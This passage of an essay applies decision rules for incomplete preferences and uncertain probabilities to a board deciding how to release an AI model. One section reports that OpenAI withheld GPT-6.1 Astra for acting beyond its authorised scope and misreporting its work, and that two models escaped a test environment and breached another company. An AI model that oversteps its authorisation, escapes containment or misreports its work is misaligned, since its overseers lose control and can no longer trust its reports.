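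Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that whatever makes outcomes good should guide the choice. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone becomes a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling. A second gamble swaps the careers between heads and tails and adds a dollar to the salary of each. Both gambles give the same chance of a fulfilling career, but the second pays slightly more. Someone who cares about pay and fulfilment therefore has a reason to take the second gamble, even if they can't rank the two careers.

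They also answer the argument from the better-informed self. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and one gamble pays a sweetened prize on heads and a plain one on tails, while another does the reverse. The player knows they will prefer one gamble to the other after the toss, but should be indifferent before it. People therefore cannot always adopt in advance an attitude they know they would have with full information.

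### Stochastic dominance without a complete ranking

*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), by Ralf Bader, argues for using stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are not comparable. This requires a definition that does not depend on a single scale of value, such as the one Francis and Gustafsson use. Under their definition, one gamble dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for at least one outcome it gives a higher chance. In Hare's game, both boxes give a 50% chance of something at least as good as A and a 50% chance of something at least as good as B. Only the right box can give A with a dollar, so it dominates.

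Francis and Gustafsson support this conclusion with a separate argument, which adds a third box that always contains the same prize as the right box but no dollar. The right box is better than the third however the coin lands. If the player is also indifferent between the third box and the left one, then by transitivity, the right box is better than the left.

The third box and the left box each give an even chance of A or B, but in opposite states. To show that this makes no difference, Francis and Gustafsson begin with outcomes that are easy to rank. If a coin toss decides whether someone eats a fruit or poison, it should not matter which side of the coin gives the fruit, whether the fruit is an apple or an orange. They then prove that it also makes no difference which side gives the apple and which gives the orange, even if the person cannot rank the two fruits. The proof uses transitivity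 and the sure-thing principle, which is the rule that people comparing two gambles should ignore states in which both give the same result.

Some critics reject the sure-thing principle because it rules out a pattern of choices, described by Maurice Allais, that they consider rational. But a board that ranks its options by a set of expected utilities already accepts the closely related independence axiom, so it has no consistent reason to turn down the bonus.

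Strengthening state-by-state reasoning can also give the board cyclic preferences. Francis and Gustafsson show this for a natural stronger rule, which ranks one gamble above another if its outcome is worse in no state and better in at least one. In their example, the three states are equally likely, A+ is better than A, and B is incomparable with both.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
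| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in the first state, and the two are incomparable in the other states. The rule therefore ranks 1 above 2, and by the same reasoning it ranks 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. Bader had published an example meant to produce such a circular ranking, but Francis and Gustafsson found that it did not quite work. A circular ranking does not refute the weaker rule that Bales and colleagues defend, which only permits choices. But Francis and Gustafsson argue that one way to justify the weaker rule, treating incomparable outcomes as neutral, also leads to the stronger one.

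The same dispute affects how a board might break a deadlock. Suppose half the members want General release, the other half want Trusted access, and somebody proposes a coin toss, which has an expected value of 6.84 - 1.6w. Now suppose the developer could instead compromise by vetting a much larger group of users, which would be worth 7.5 without a strong attempt and -150 with one. The compromise has an expected value of 7.425 - 1.5w, which is higher than the toss's at every weight. But it doesn't beat either of the original options at every weight, because General release is better at a weight of 0.5 and Trusted access is better at 3. A board that reasoned only from final results might miss that the compromise beats the toss, because it would compare the compromise with each option and find no ranking.

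### When each utility belongs to a different person

The utilities in the set can also belong to different people, such as board members, hospital patients and researchers who would use the model. Ranking by agreement then becomes the Pareto rule, which ranks A above B if A is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

How much this rule settles depends on who takes part. If everyone's weight lies between 0.5 and 3, only General release and Trusted access remain. Adding someone with a weight of 0.1 brings back Open weights, because that person slightly prefers it to General release. Adding someone with a weight of 25 brings back Withhold. With both in the group, everyone agrees only that General release is better than Old filter. The rule then settles no more than state-by-state dominance did, although most of the group may be close to agreement.

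The lack of a single ranking blocks a release if the group decides to withhold the model until everyone prefers releasing it, but does not block one by itself. Under this rule, the person with a weight of 25 could block Trusted access because they consider it 1.04 units worse than withholding, even though everyone with a weight of 3 or less considers it at least 3.36 units better. The group could not weigh one person's small objection against larger gains to many others. To overrule the objection by adding up these figures, the group would have to assume that a unit means the same for each person, which the Pareto rule does not require.

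A veto also favours the default. If the group instead published the model's weights unless everyone preferred another option, the person with a weight of 0.1 could insist on Open weights. In either case, members have an incentive to exaggerate their objections to win concessions.

A group could limit the veto to serious objections. Cailloux and Destercke describe ELECTRE III, a method for comparing options on several criteria that does not rank one option above another if the first does much worse on any single criterion. If the group treated each person as a criterion, someone who stood to lose 1.04 units might not be able to block Trusted access, while someone who stood to lose 50 could. The group would still have to decide how large a loss is serious and whether the same limit should apply to everyone.

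The wording of the Pareto rule also matters. The philosopher Brian Hedden notes that many famous authors use "not worse" where the standard rule has "at least as good". The two wordings differ when a person finds some outcomes incomparable, and Hedden shows that "not worse" can then produce circular rankings. The three gambles illustrate this if the columns stand for three people instead of three states. Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 for the first person and not worse for the others. The same pattern ranks gamble 2 above gamble 3, and gamble 3 above gamble 1. A group that adopts the Pareto rule should therefore require a release to be at least as good as the alternative for everyone.

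### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. It was better than earlier models at avoiding "laziness", or giving up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between these qualities. A more persistent model can finish more work, but it may also get round an obstacle by doing something nobody authorised. Earlier that summer, two OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face.

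People who weigh persistence and authorisation differently could disagree about whether such a model is better than its predecessor. OpenAI did not need to settle this, because a minimum standard for authorisation works like a veto on any model that falls below it. The standard avoids the need to decide how much persistence would make up for a given loss of authorisation, but it also means that no improvement in persistence can make up for even a small shortfall in authorisation.

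A company with a complete ranking could have made the same decision by giving unauthorised actions a single, very high weight, so the decision is not evidence that OpenAI lacked such a ranking. Jain also compared the model with a standard on authorisation, not with earlier models, so it may have improved on them in both respects and still fallen short of the standard.

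## Uncertain probabilities and the rules for handling them

A board may agree on every value in its table and still have no good estimate of the chance of a strong attempt. In the running example this chance is 1%, but Trusted access has a higher expected value than General release once the chance is above about 2.0%. Several rules let the board use every probability consistent with its evidence instead of settling on one. Some of these rules only shorten the list of options, while others choose a single option.

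### Why a range may fit the evidence better

Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another, which may be bent, has never been tossed. Someone who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 50% for both. But ten heads in a row should barely change the first estimate and greatly change the second. Giving a range for each coin, such as 47% to 53% for the first and 20% to 80% for the second, shows this difference.

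People also bet differently when they do not know the odds. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black is less likely than red. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability of black fits both choices. Because these choices break Savage's sure-thing principle, Cailloux and Destercke mention the urn as evidence that people do not always follow expected utility, though this does not settle whether they should.

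A set of probabilities contains all the probability assignments that the evidence leaves open. Let p again be the chance of a strong attempt, with the chance of a weak one fixed at 0.09. Suppose the board can rule out values of p below 0.002 and above 0.03, but none in between. Even a record of 30 comparable releases without a strong attempt would narrow this range only slightly.

As p rises from the bottom of its range to the top, the expected value of General release falls from 9.20 to 0.52 and that of Trusted access falls from 3.95 to 3.28, while Withhold stays at 0. As with the weight on harms, an option that is worth more than another at both ends of the range is worth more throughout.

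Someone who believes in single probabilities would tell the board to spread its belief over the range and use the average p, since an option's expected value depends on p only through its average. If the board treats all values of p as equally likely, the average is 1.6%. If it spreads its belief evenly over the logarithm of p, the average is about 1.0%. General release ranks first in both cases, and Trusted access would rank first only if the average were in roughly the top third of the range. This is a serious objection, because a board that accepts such an average needs no further rule. But neither way of spreading belief comes from the evidence. If a board member argued for an average of 2.5%, the others could not prove it wrong.

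### Rules that may leave several options

Interval dominance ranks one option above another if the first option's lowest expected value over the range is higher than the second's highest. The expected value is at least 3.28 for Trusted access and at least 0.52 for General release, so both rank above Withhold. The rule does not rank Trusted access and General release against each other, because their intervals of expected value overlap.

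Maximality, a rule developed by the statistician Peter Walley, compares two options at the same p. One beats the other if it has the higher expected value for every p in the set, and an option is maximal if no available option beats it. This again ranks options by agreement, with probabilities in place of utility functions. E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value for at least one p in the set.

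All three rules remove Withhold and keep Trusted access and General release. To see how the rules differ, suppose the developer also considers a staged release, which starts with vetted users and gradually opens to the public. The staged release is worth 5.5 at p = 0.002 and 1.5 at p = 0.03.

| Release option | Value at p = 0.002 | Value at p = 0.03 | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
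|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | out | out | out |
| Trusted access | 3.95 | 3.28 | stays | stays | stays |
| General release | 9.20 | 0.52 | stays | stays | stays |
| Old filter | 8.01 | -2.04 | stays | out | out |
| Open weights | 1.10 | -10.44 | out | out | out |
| Staged release | 5.50 | 1.50 | stays | stays | out |

Interval dominance keeps Old filter, even though General release is better in every state. The rule compares General release at p = 0.03 with Old filter at p = 0.002, as if attackers' behavior could depend on which filter the developer installed. It is therefore a poor rule for options that face the same attackers, but it is useful when separate teams supplied the ranges and the board cannot tell whether they assumed the same p.

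The staged release is not the best option at any p, because General release is worth more until p reaches about 2.4% and Trusted access is worth more from about 1.5% upwards. Neither option alone beats it for every p, since the staged release is worth more than Trusted access at the bottom of the range and more than General release at the top. A coin toss between General release and Trusted access would beat it at every p, and would be worth 6.58 at the bottom of the range and 1.90 at the top.

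Critics therefore complain that maximality keeps an option that no belief about p could justify as the best. Its defenders can reply that the coin toss may not be a real option, since a developer could hardly justify to a hospital releasing a dangerous model to the public on a coin toss. No single alternative beats the staged release for every p unless the board allows the toss. If it does, maximality also removes the staged release, and the two rules agree.

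E-admissibility has the opposite problem, because it can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose a board is choosing among Trusted access, General release and the staged release, and one member is convinced that p is 0.002 while another is convinced that it is 0.03. The staged release is the second choice of both. Levi's rule tests only whether some belief that fits the evidence would justify an option. Two people who hold different beliefs and must make one decision together may reasonably want a different test.

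### Rules that choose one option

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value. An option's worst-case expected value is the lowest one it has under any probability in the set. This rule explains the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. In the worst case, a bet on red wins a third of the time and a bet on black never wins. Also in the worst case, a bet on "black or yellow" wins two thirds of the time and a bet on "red or yellow" wins a third of the time. In the release example, the rule picks Trusted access, which has a worst-case expected value of 3.28.

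The main objection to the rule is that only one end of the range counts. Trusted access and General release both do worst at p = 0.03, so the board acts as if it were certain of a 3% chance. General release is 5.25 units better than Trusted access at the bottom of the range and only 2.76 units worse at the top, but the larger advantage doesn't affect the choice. Defenders of the rule can reply that in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory the set of probabilities comes from a person's own preferences and need not contain every probability the person cannot disprove, so a board that finds the rule too cautious may have included values it does not take seriously. This is a good answer for someone who already has preferences, but it is less helpful to a board that wants to use the rule to decide what to prefer.

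Leonid Hurwicz's rule also counts the best case. It gives each option the value

α × (lowest value) + (1 - α) × (highest value),

where α lies between 0 and 1. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, calls α the pessimism index. With α at 0.5, General release scores 4.86 and Trusted access 3.62, and Trusted access comes first once α is above about 0.66. In this example, choosing α is just another way of choosing p. Both options are at their worst at one end of the range and at their best at the other, so an α of 0.5 gives the same scores as a p of 1.6%, and an α of 0.66 corresponds to the break-even point of 2.0%. A board that could not agree on p is unlikely to agree on α either. It might do better by fixing α once for all its releases, before anyone knows which option it favours.

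Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret at each p is the gap between its expected value and that of the best available option. The largest regret is 2.76 for General release (at p = 0.03, where Trusted access is best) and 5.25 for Trusted access (at p = 0.002, where General release is best), so the rule picks General release.

| Release option | Lowest expected value | Hurwicz score, α = 0.5 | Largest regret |
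|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 9.20 |
| Trusted access | 3.28 | 3.62 | 5.25 |
| General release | 0.52 | 4.86 | 2.76 |
| Staged release | 1.50 | 3.50 | 3.70 |

With the same values and the same range, the worst-case rule therefore leads to a release for vetted users, while minimax regret leads to a public release. They differ because minimax regret counts failing to gain 5.25 units as much as losing them, whereas the worst-case rule ignores any benefit that would arise only if attacks turned out to be rare.

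### Minimax regret depends on the menu

Suppose the developer could instead build the model into a tool for hospital security teams. The tool is useful only if there are attackers to stop, so it is worth 0 at p = 0.002 and 8 at p = 0.03. Its largest regret is 9.20, so it is not the minimax-regret choice. But adding it as an option raises the largest regret for General release from 2.76 to 7.48, while the largest regret for Trusted access stays at 5.25. The minimax-regret choice therefore moves from General release to Trusted access, although the values of those two options have not changed.

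The new choice is also odd because Trusted access is no longer best for any p. General release beats it when p is below about 1.7%, and the tool beats it above that. A coin toss between General release and the tool would be worth 4.60 at one end of the range and 4.26 at the other, and would be worth more than Trusted access at every p.

Denœux gives a similar case with four stocks and three economic scenarios. Under minimax regret, the best stock has a largest regret of 26, against 27 for the runner-up. Adding a stock that pays 100 in one scenario and nothing in the other two raises the best stock's largest regret to 30 but leaves the runner-up's at 27, so the runner-up now ranks first.

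A defender of the rule can say that regret ought to work this way. If the developer could have had 8 units at p = 0.03, ending up with 0.52 is a bigger mistake than if the most it could have had was 3.28. This is plausible for a board that others will judge by what it could have done. But the rule also lets whoever draws up the list of options steer the decision by adding one that nobody will choose. The board should therefore fix the list before anyone calculates regrets and include only options it could really carry out.

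### Choosing with no probabilities at all

If a board refuses to give even a range, it can apply the same kinds of rule to the outcomes in the original table instead of to expected values. Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the option with the best worst outcome. This is Withhold, whose worst outcome is 0, compared with -20 for Trusted access and -300 for General release. Minimax regret also picks Withhold. Withhold's largest regret is 12, the benefit of Open weights when nobody attempts serious misuse, compared with 20 for Trusted access and 300 for General release.

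These results would be the same even if the chance of a strong attempt were one in a billion. Such caution makes sense only if the board knows nothing about p, and even a little knowledge can change the ranking. Trusted access beats Withhold whenever p is below about 16.7%, so a board that is sure p is below that threshold can rank the two without a more precise estimate.

Another rule, named after Laplace, treats all states as equally likely. It also ranks Withhold first, because the average outcome is -4 for Trusted access and -94 for General release. But the ranking depends on how the board divides the states. If the board splits "no serious attempt" into five states according to which of five teams will win a football league, Trusted access averages about 0.57 and comes first. In Denœux's version of this example, an investor splits one economic scenario by whether there is life on Mars,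 and the rule then recommends a different stock.

Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz looked for a rule without such faults. They required that splitting a state into duplicates or relabelling the options and states should make no difference. Removing options should not change which of the rest are best, as long as one of the best remains. The rule should also respect state-by-state dominance. They proved that under these conditions and some technical assumptions, the choice can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. Denœux considers this a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule when a decision-maker knows nothing about which state is the true one.

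The argument is weak in the release example, where the middle column would stop mattering. With α below about 2.0%, Hurwicz's rule would rank Open weights first despite its loss of 100 after a weak attempt. A board that expects a weak attempt 9% of the time would be right to reject that ranking, but the theorem does not apply to such a board because it is not completely ignorant.

### Who chooses the range, and when it widens

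The worst-case rule and minimax regret disagree only when the top of the range is between about 2.0% and 3.9%, as it is in the example, at 3%. Below that, both rules pick General release, and above it, both pick Trusted access. A board member who wants a public release could therefore get one by arguing for a lower maximum, and one who opposes it could raise the maximum by bringing in a single alarmed expert. Someone also has to choose a single probability, and that choice is harder to defend because a single number is a more precise claim, but a range can look more objective than it is.

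New evidence can also widen a range of probabilities. Suppose a criminal group will attack either banks or hospitals, and the board is confident that the chance of each is exactly 50%. An anonymous informant then names one of the two as the target. The board doesn't know how reliable the informant is, so the chance that the tip is right could be anything from 10% to 90%, whichever target the group has chosen. Whether the tip names banks or hospitals, the chance that hospitals are the target goes from exactly 50% to somewhere between 10% and 90%.

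This effect, called dilation, can lead to strange decisions. Suppose extra protection for hospital networks brings a net gain of 3 if hospitals are the target and a net loss of 1 if they are not. Before the tip, the protection's expected value is 1. After the tip, whichever version arrives, its worst-case expected value is -0.6. A board that follows the worst-case rule would therefore choose the protection before reading the tip and reject it afterwards, so it would do better not to read the tip.

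One reply is that the wider range is accurate, because the chance of an attack on hospitals now depends on an informant about whom the board knows almost nothing. Another is that the board can make a plan before it reads the tip and keep to it. That would work, but anyone who gives this reply accepts that applying the worst-case rule afresh after each piece of news can go wrong. Maximality and E-admissibility are less exposed to the problem because, after the tip, they permit both buying the protection and refusing it, so the board may at least carry out its original plan.

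### Published estimates for AI-enabled cyberattacks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the risk with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network breaks an attack down into linked variables and gives each one a probability distribution that depends on the variables feeding into it. New evidence about one variable then updates the estimates for the rest. The paper's example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or data. Variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of the email filter determine how likely an employee is to open a malicious email.

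They argue that distributions avoid the false precision of single figures. But their network is an illustration and gives no estimate of the overall risk, so there is no range to compare with the board's. They also found that no standard method yet exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. In one experiment from the evidence they collected, automated phishing emails had a click-through rate of 54%, against 12% for traditional ones. A developer would still have to estimate how many attacks this implies and how much harm they would do once filters and staff training have adapted.

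Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did put numbers into such networks. They built nine models of different kinds of attack, each of which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these factors. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. For the other scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates while playing five different experts.

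For the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. By comparison, the board's range for p spans a factor of 15. The humans' average lay above the middle half of their own distribution because a few very large values pulled it up. Their uncertainty also grew with the assumed ability of the AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

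The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 15% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. A board that uses a range for p but a single figure of -300 for the loss may therefore be leaving out much of its uncertainty.

The study also suggests that an expert's range is an unreliable guide to how wrong the expert may be. If experts allowed for disagreement, they would give wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. The simulated experts agreed more closely with one another than the humans did, but Murray and colleagues warn that this may only mean the five characters were too similar.

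They gave every expert equal weight and combined the estimates into one distribution. A board that prefers a set of probabilities could keep the nine experts' distributions separate and check whether one release option is better than another under all of them. The board would first have to add a factor to the model for how easily attackers can get access to the AI. The model assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of it, so without that factor the estimated harm from misuse would be the same for Open weights and Trusted access.

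Anterola and colleagues do include such a factor, and they look for conclusions that hold throughout a range, as maximality does. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. They compare this with a reference point of $1 billion, taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in a Californian law. The harm from public access is above $1 billion whether cybercrime already costs the world $100 billion or $1 trillion a year. Their result for trusted access is less stable, because the harm is below $1 billion at the low and central estimates of the cost of cybercrime but close to $1 billion near the top of the range.

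The conclusion about public access also holds under one large change to the model. Anterola and colleagues' estimate leaves out any use of AI for defence, which could offset much of the harm from simple attacks such as phishing. If defenders offset all of that harm, about $18 billion a year would remain. But the range reflects uncertainty only in the present cost of cybercrime, because they have not yet included the uncertainty in their other inputs. On their central figures, a vetting scheme would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the harm below $1 billion, and they say that only an audit could show whether a real scheme does so.

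## Choosing among the options that remain

If the probability p of a strong attempt could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.03, General release and Trusted access are both undominated. The worst-case rule and minimax regret lead to different choices between them. A board that trusts neither rule can pick either option, continue what it is already doing, or put off the decision until it knows more about p.

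### Any undominated option is permissible

An option is permissible if choosing it would not be a mistake by the board's own standards. The simplest rule for a partial order lets the board choose any undominated option. This rule departs from orthodox decision theory, which, as Bales and colleagues note, treats people with incomplete preferences as irrational and so gives them no advice.

Permissible options need not be equally good, as the small-improvement test showed for Trusted access and General release. Denœux mentions methods that produce only a set of chosen options. One can build a ranking from such a set by treating everything in it as equally desirable, but that ranking would misstate the board's view of these two options.

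The main weakness of this answer is that it lets a developer choose for reasons that are not in the table. A developer that earns more from General release could choose it every time the options are unranked without breaking the rule. The developer could guard against this by fixing a tie-breaking procedure before it knows which option the procedure will favour. Permissibility also applies to one choice at a time, so several permissible choices in a row can leave a developer worse off than doing nothing.

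### The status quo rule

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, assumes that people leave the status quo only for an option with a higher expected value under every probability in their set. He calls this inertia. Under this rule, a developer that starts from Withhold can move to Trusted access, which is worth at least 3.28 across the range, or to General release, which is worth at least 0.52. It cannot then switch between them, because each is better for some values of p.

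| Present position | Moves allowed if p is between 0.2% and 3% | Moves allowed if p is between 0.2% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Trusted access or General release | Trusted access |
| Trusted access | none | none |
| General release | none | none |
| Old filter | General release | General release |

The developer's first move away from Withhold therefore determines the outcome unless the evidence changes. Bewley points out that two people with the same preferences may choose differently, and neither will then want to switch. But under the worst-case rule, a developer that had already chosen General release would switch to Trusted access.

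If p may be as high as 0.05, the expected value of General release could be -5.68, so a developer that is withholding the model can no longer move to it. That developer can still move to Trusted access, which is worth at least 2.80. But a developer that already runs General release cannot withdraw it, because it is worth 9.20 at the lowest p in the range. The evidence is too weak to justify either starting General release or withdrawing it. Evidence that narrows the range can justify a change. If it ruled out every p below about 0.020, the developer would move from General release to Trusted access.

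Bewley defends inertia only as consistent with rationality and as a way to avoid frequent changes of plan. He says it would be equally rational to choose something incomparable with the starting point. He wanted to explain economic behaviour, such as people's reluctance to buy insurance when the chance of a loss is vague. A developer that wants to justify a decision needs a further reason to favour one starting point. It could argue for Withhold as the starting point on the ground that the people a release puts at risk have not agreed to it.

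Requiring a strong safety argument before release resembles the status quo rule with Withhold as the starting point. The developer must show that release is acceptable on any reasonable reading of the evidence, but does not have to defend withholding in the same way. This comparison is an interpretation, since a framework can require a safety argument without using a set of probabilities. A safety argument also usually concerns only harm, whereas Bewley's rule counts benefits too, so a large enough benefit could justify a release that no safety argument would support.

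The starting point strongly affects the decision, and a developer could manipulate it. In one version of Bewley's theory, a person compares new alternatives with what they had planned to do, rather than with what they are doing now. A developer that had scheduled a public launch could then call General release its status quo and cancel only if cancelling were better for every p. Requiring Withhold as the starting point, whatever the developer has planned, prevents this.

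Inertia can also be a mistake when the person knows a new option may appear. In Bewley's example, someone borrows against an uncertain income and ignores a small chance that insurance will become available later. Borrowing slightly more, and planning to buy some insurance if it does, would be better under every probability in the set, however small that chance is. Similarly, a developer that expects test results in three months should count waiting for them as one of its options now.

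### Waiting for more evidence

Suppose a test would show whether p is 0.002 or 0.03, and the board thinks the two equally likely. If the board makes a final decision now, it should use the average, 0.016, at which General release has the highest expected value, 4.86. If it decides after the test, it will choose General release if p is 0.002, for an expected value of 9.20, and Trusted access if p is 0.03, for 3.28. The average of these is 6.24, so waiting is better if the loss from waiting is less than 1.38.

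A test that is right only 80% of the time would be worth about 0.58, and one that is right less than about 66% of the time would be worth nothing, because the board would choose General release whatever the result. The calculation needs a probability for each value of p, which the board may not have. But even a perfect test is worth at most about 1.81, whatever those probabilities are.

The loss from waiting depends on what the developer does in the meantime. Suppose the model will be useful for a year, with benefits and risks that build up evenly. Withholding the model during a perfect test is better than making a final choice of General release now if the test takes less than about 2.7 months. If vetted users have access during the test, waiting is better for tests of up to about 6.3 months.

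If the developer can withdraw General release later, it could open the service now, run the test at the same time and switch to Trusted access if p turned out to be 0.03. On the same assumptions, this is better than either kind of delay. The case for waiting therefore depends on how hard the first choice is to reverse.

If one option is irreversible and more information is coming, a comparison of expected values that ignores that information favours the irreversible option too much, even for someone who is not risk-averse. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point about building on wild land in 1974, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Arrow and Fisher called the value that such a comparison leaves out quasi-option value.

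A developer can close accounts on a hosted service, but it cannot recall published weights, because other people have copies. Suppose Open weights were worth 25 instead of 12 when nobody attempts serious misuse. Its expected value at the average p would then be 6.95, the highest of any option. But a developer that published now could not change to Trusted access if p turned out to be 0.03. Deciding after the test would be worth 8.09, which is 1.14 more than publishing now. The developer could offer General release during the test and publish the weights only if p turned out to be 0.002. This would be better than publishing now if the test took less than about 4.2 months.

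Hosted access is only partly reversible. Closing an account does not undo an attack the user has already carried out or remove what they have learned from the model. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for instance if a patient dies before researchers find a treatment that the model would have helped them find sooner.

### The money-pump argument

If the options are still unranked after testing, the board may have to make several choices over time. A money pump is a series of choices that leaves someone with less than they could have kept for free, even though no choice in the series goes against their preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such series to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational.

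The earlier pair of swaps between Trusted access and General release is a simple money pump. The developer gives up the version of Trusted access with faster vetting (4.1 in the first two states) for General release, and by the time it swaps back, only the original version with slower vetting (4) is available. But its preferences don't require either swap, so it might stay with General release.

Gustafsson argues that if the series as a whole is irrational, at least one of the choices in it must be irrational too. He thinks it cannot be the return to Trusted access, because the faster version was no longer available and the board did not prefer General release to the slower version. The mistake must therefore have been giving up the faster version. This suggests that the board should not give up an option if doing so could leave it with a worse version of that option and could not bring it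 anything better.

Gustafsson's argument for the precaution depends on his claim that returning to Trusted access would not be irrational. He says the argument applies whatever the board expects to choose later, even if the board is certain that it would stay with General release.

A board that takes the precaution avoids this loss but can suffer another. Suppose a partner company makes the developer up to four offers, one at a time, and the board knows all of them in advance. The board starts with the faster Trusted access, and the series ends as soon as it accepts an offer.

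| Offer | If the board accepts | If the board declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original Trusted access (4 in the first two states) | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Even slower Trusted access (3.9 in the first two states) | Offer 3 |
| 3 | General release | Offer 4 |
| 4 | A less reliable General release (0.1 lower in every state) | Keeps the faster Trusted access (4.1) |

The board can work out what to do by starting from the last offer.

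- **Offer 4**: Neither the less reliable General release nor the faster Trusted access is better for every p, so the board might choose either.
- **Offer 3**: Declining might leave the board with the less reliable General release, and could not bring it anything better than General release. The precaution therefore tells it to accept.
- **Offer 2**: The board now has a choice between the slowest Trusted access and, if it declines, General release. It does not rank these two, so it might choose either.
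- **Offer 1**: Declining might leave the board with the slowest Trusted access, and could not bring it anything better than the original version. The precaution again tells it to accept.

The board therefore accepts the first offer and ends up with the original version, although it could have kept the faster one by declining all four offers. This time the precaution required the choice that led to the loss. Gustafsson adds that a longer, similar series could make the loss ruinous.

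Gustafsson's argument applies even if nobody will ever make the board these offers, because he holds that whether someone's preferences are rational should not depend on the situations they happen to face. But his argument needs other assumptions, which a defender of incomplete preferences can question. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that money-pump arguments are not theorems and calls one assumption in the argument for completeness likely false.

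Gustafsson assumes, for example, that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, not on options the board has already lost. Under Bewley's rule, the choice can also depend on the starting point. A board that follows this rule would keep the faster Trusted access throughout, because no offer is better for every p. The drawback is that the board would also refuse General release, which it has no reason to think is worse.

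### Sticking to a plan

Another reply to money-pump arguments is resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it. A board that planned to keep the faster Trusted access would decline all four offers and lose nothing. Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies.

The most demanding form requires the board to follow its plan even when it would prefer not to, which means acting against its own judgment. The board could instead change its preferences to fit the plan, so that it ranks the faster Trusted access above General release. But it would then have given up the incomplete preferences it was trying to defend.

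The board could also bind itself, for instance with a contract that makes it impossible to leave Trusted access. Gustafsson replies that this is an extra option, which may not be available in the original problem and may have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. He also doesn't accept that a board should care about keeping to a plan for its own sake. A developer may have a better reason to keep to its plan, since customers and regulators rely on what it announces. But the board should then count the harm from breaking its word when it values the outcomes, and that might be enough to rank the options.

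A board with incomplete preferences needs only a weaker form of resolute choice, in which it follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this. But he sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan at offer 4. The board left the less reliable General release out of its plan because it could have had the better version, which is no longer available by then.

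This is a fair objection to the claim that rationality *requires* the board to keep to its plan, but it is weaker against a board that simply decides to do so. At offer 4 the board does not prefer to depart from the plan, so by its own standards it loses nothing by keeping to it. In practice, however, a plan covers only the offers the board foresees.

### Refusing options worse than those already turned down

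A board can avoid these losses without a plan if it records the options it has turned down and refuses anything worse than one of them. After giving up the faster Trusted access for General release, it would refuse to return to the slower version. In the series of four offers, a board that declined offer 1 would also have to decline offer 2, which is worse. If it then declined General release, it would have to decline the less reliable version too. It would end up with either General release or the faster Trusted access, rather than a worse version of something it could have kept.

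A drawback of this rule is that the board's history affects its choices. Two boards with the same options, values and evidence may have to choose differently because they turned down different things. Gustafsson argues against a similar reply on the grounds that a lost option is a sunk cost and should not affect what someone does next. This objection would be decisive if the record could outweigh a real advantage, but the board uses its record only when neither option is better. It then needs some way to choose, and using the record protects it from loss, while a coin toss does not.

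However, the board's record must not outweigh new evidence. Suppose the developer has changed to General release and then learns that p is 0.03. The original Trusted access is now worth 3.28, against 0.52 for General release, but a rigid version of the rule would forbid switching to it because the board once turned down the faster version. The board should therefore use its record only to choose among undominated options. It also needs an exception for cases where every available option is worse than one it has turned down, as might happen if a regulator closed the public service and left only Withhold and the slower Trusted access.

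Each refusal limits what the board may do later, so the rule could seem to give it a complete ranking, but that apparent ranking would depend on the order of the offers. A board that gave up the faster Trusted access for General release, and then refused a slower version of Trusted access, would appear to rank General release higher. If it had started with General release, changed to Trusted access and then refused a less reliable General release, it would appear to have the opposite ranking. Whoever sets the order of the offers could therefore influence which release the developer ends up with.

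## Risk thresholds as decision rules

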